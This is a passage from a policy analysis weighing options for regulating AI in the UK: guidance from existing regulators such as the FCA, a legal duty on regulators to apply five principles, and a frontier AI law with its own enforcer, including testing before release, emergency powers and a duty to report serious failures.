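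Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the House of Lords in June that existing regulators, rather than a single AI regulator, should apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The FCA and the companies Mills consulted also prefer to keep the existing rules.

This approach works well for the part of the problem regulators can already reach. The FCA knows far more about pensions than a new AI regulator would. It could publish an example of how a bank should test a model after an update, and supervisors could start using it immediately. A bank that followed the example might catch the error before any customer saw it. Parliament would not have to pass a new law, and developers would have no new reason to avoid Britain.

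Clearer guidance for banks will not help someone who asks a developer's own chatbot about their pension. Relying on guidance also means that hundreds of companies must each check for a fault that the developer could fix. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the current law "patchy and confused". Guidance can make it less confusing, but most of the gaps need legislation.

### Making regulators apply the five principles

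In its 2023 white paper, the government said it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the paper's five principles. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, wants a cross-sector law based on principles and outcomes. An earlier bill of his would also have created an AI authority. In the June debate, according to Westminster Brief, he called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach". He also quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which considers the government's approach out of step with public attitudes.

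A legal duty would be most useful to regulators that doubt whether they may consider AI risks. It would require them to consider fairness, transparency and redress alongside growth, and would make their plans easier to compare. People could go to court if a regulator ignored the principles completely, but a duty to "have regard" to them would still let the regulator decide that other considerations matter more.

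The proposal's weakness is that it gives regulators more to consider without extending their powers to more companies. The FCA would have to consider whether people misled about their pensions could get redress, but it still could not order the developer to pay them. A duty on regulators would therefore work better as part of a wider law than on its own.

### A frontier AI law with its own enforcer

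Two parliamentary committees want Parliament to regulate developers directly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong sanctions for companies that damage people's rights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks several measures may be needed together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention on AI safety. Some peers have asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

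The main advantage of regulating the developer directly is that the law would apply to the company able to fix the fault. A regulator could require the developer to test its update for illegal images, report the failure quickly and give every customer the same correction. It could also suspend the new version in Britain while the old one kept working. One such decision would benefit the bank, the platform and the chatbot's users.

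Support for testing is also wider than support for a new regulator. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called in early December for testing before release to become the norm. She did not necessarily mean a legal requirement, which is what Reynolds disputes.

Reynolds's best argument is that Britain depends on models made elsewhere. If a legal duty led developers to withhold them, British companies and cyber defenders would have worse tools while attackers abroad had better ones. He told the BBC that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, disagrees and thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

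Byrne is right about the law. Parliament already sets conditions for foreign cars, medicines and social networks, and the European Union has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. But Reynolds's point is about bargaining power, and the EU is a much larger market. A developer might accept rules there that it would not accept for Britain alone.

Smith quotes figures on model releases that give some idea of how much a frontier AI law might delay or reduce access to models. The share that developers delayed or withheld was only four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain, which has no such law. The gap is smaller than warnings about losing access suggest, though it does not isolate the effect of AI law. Even a single delay could matter a great deal if it involved the best model for finding weaknesses in banks' software.

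The drawbacks would depend heavily on what the law required. Requiring a licence for every update could delay useful fixes as well as dangerous changes. An emergency power would cause less delay, but a regulator that used it too readily could cut off services that hospitals and banks relied on. The regulator also could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

A duty to report serious failures would be easier to introduce first. It would apply after something had gone wrong, so it need not delay any release. In the example, the developer would have to tell an enforcer about the pension and image faults as soon as it discovered them, and the enforcer could warn the bank and the platform that morning.
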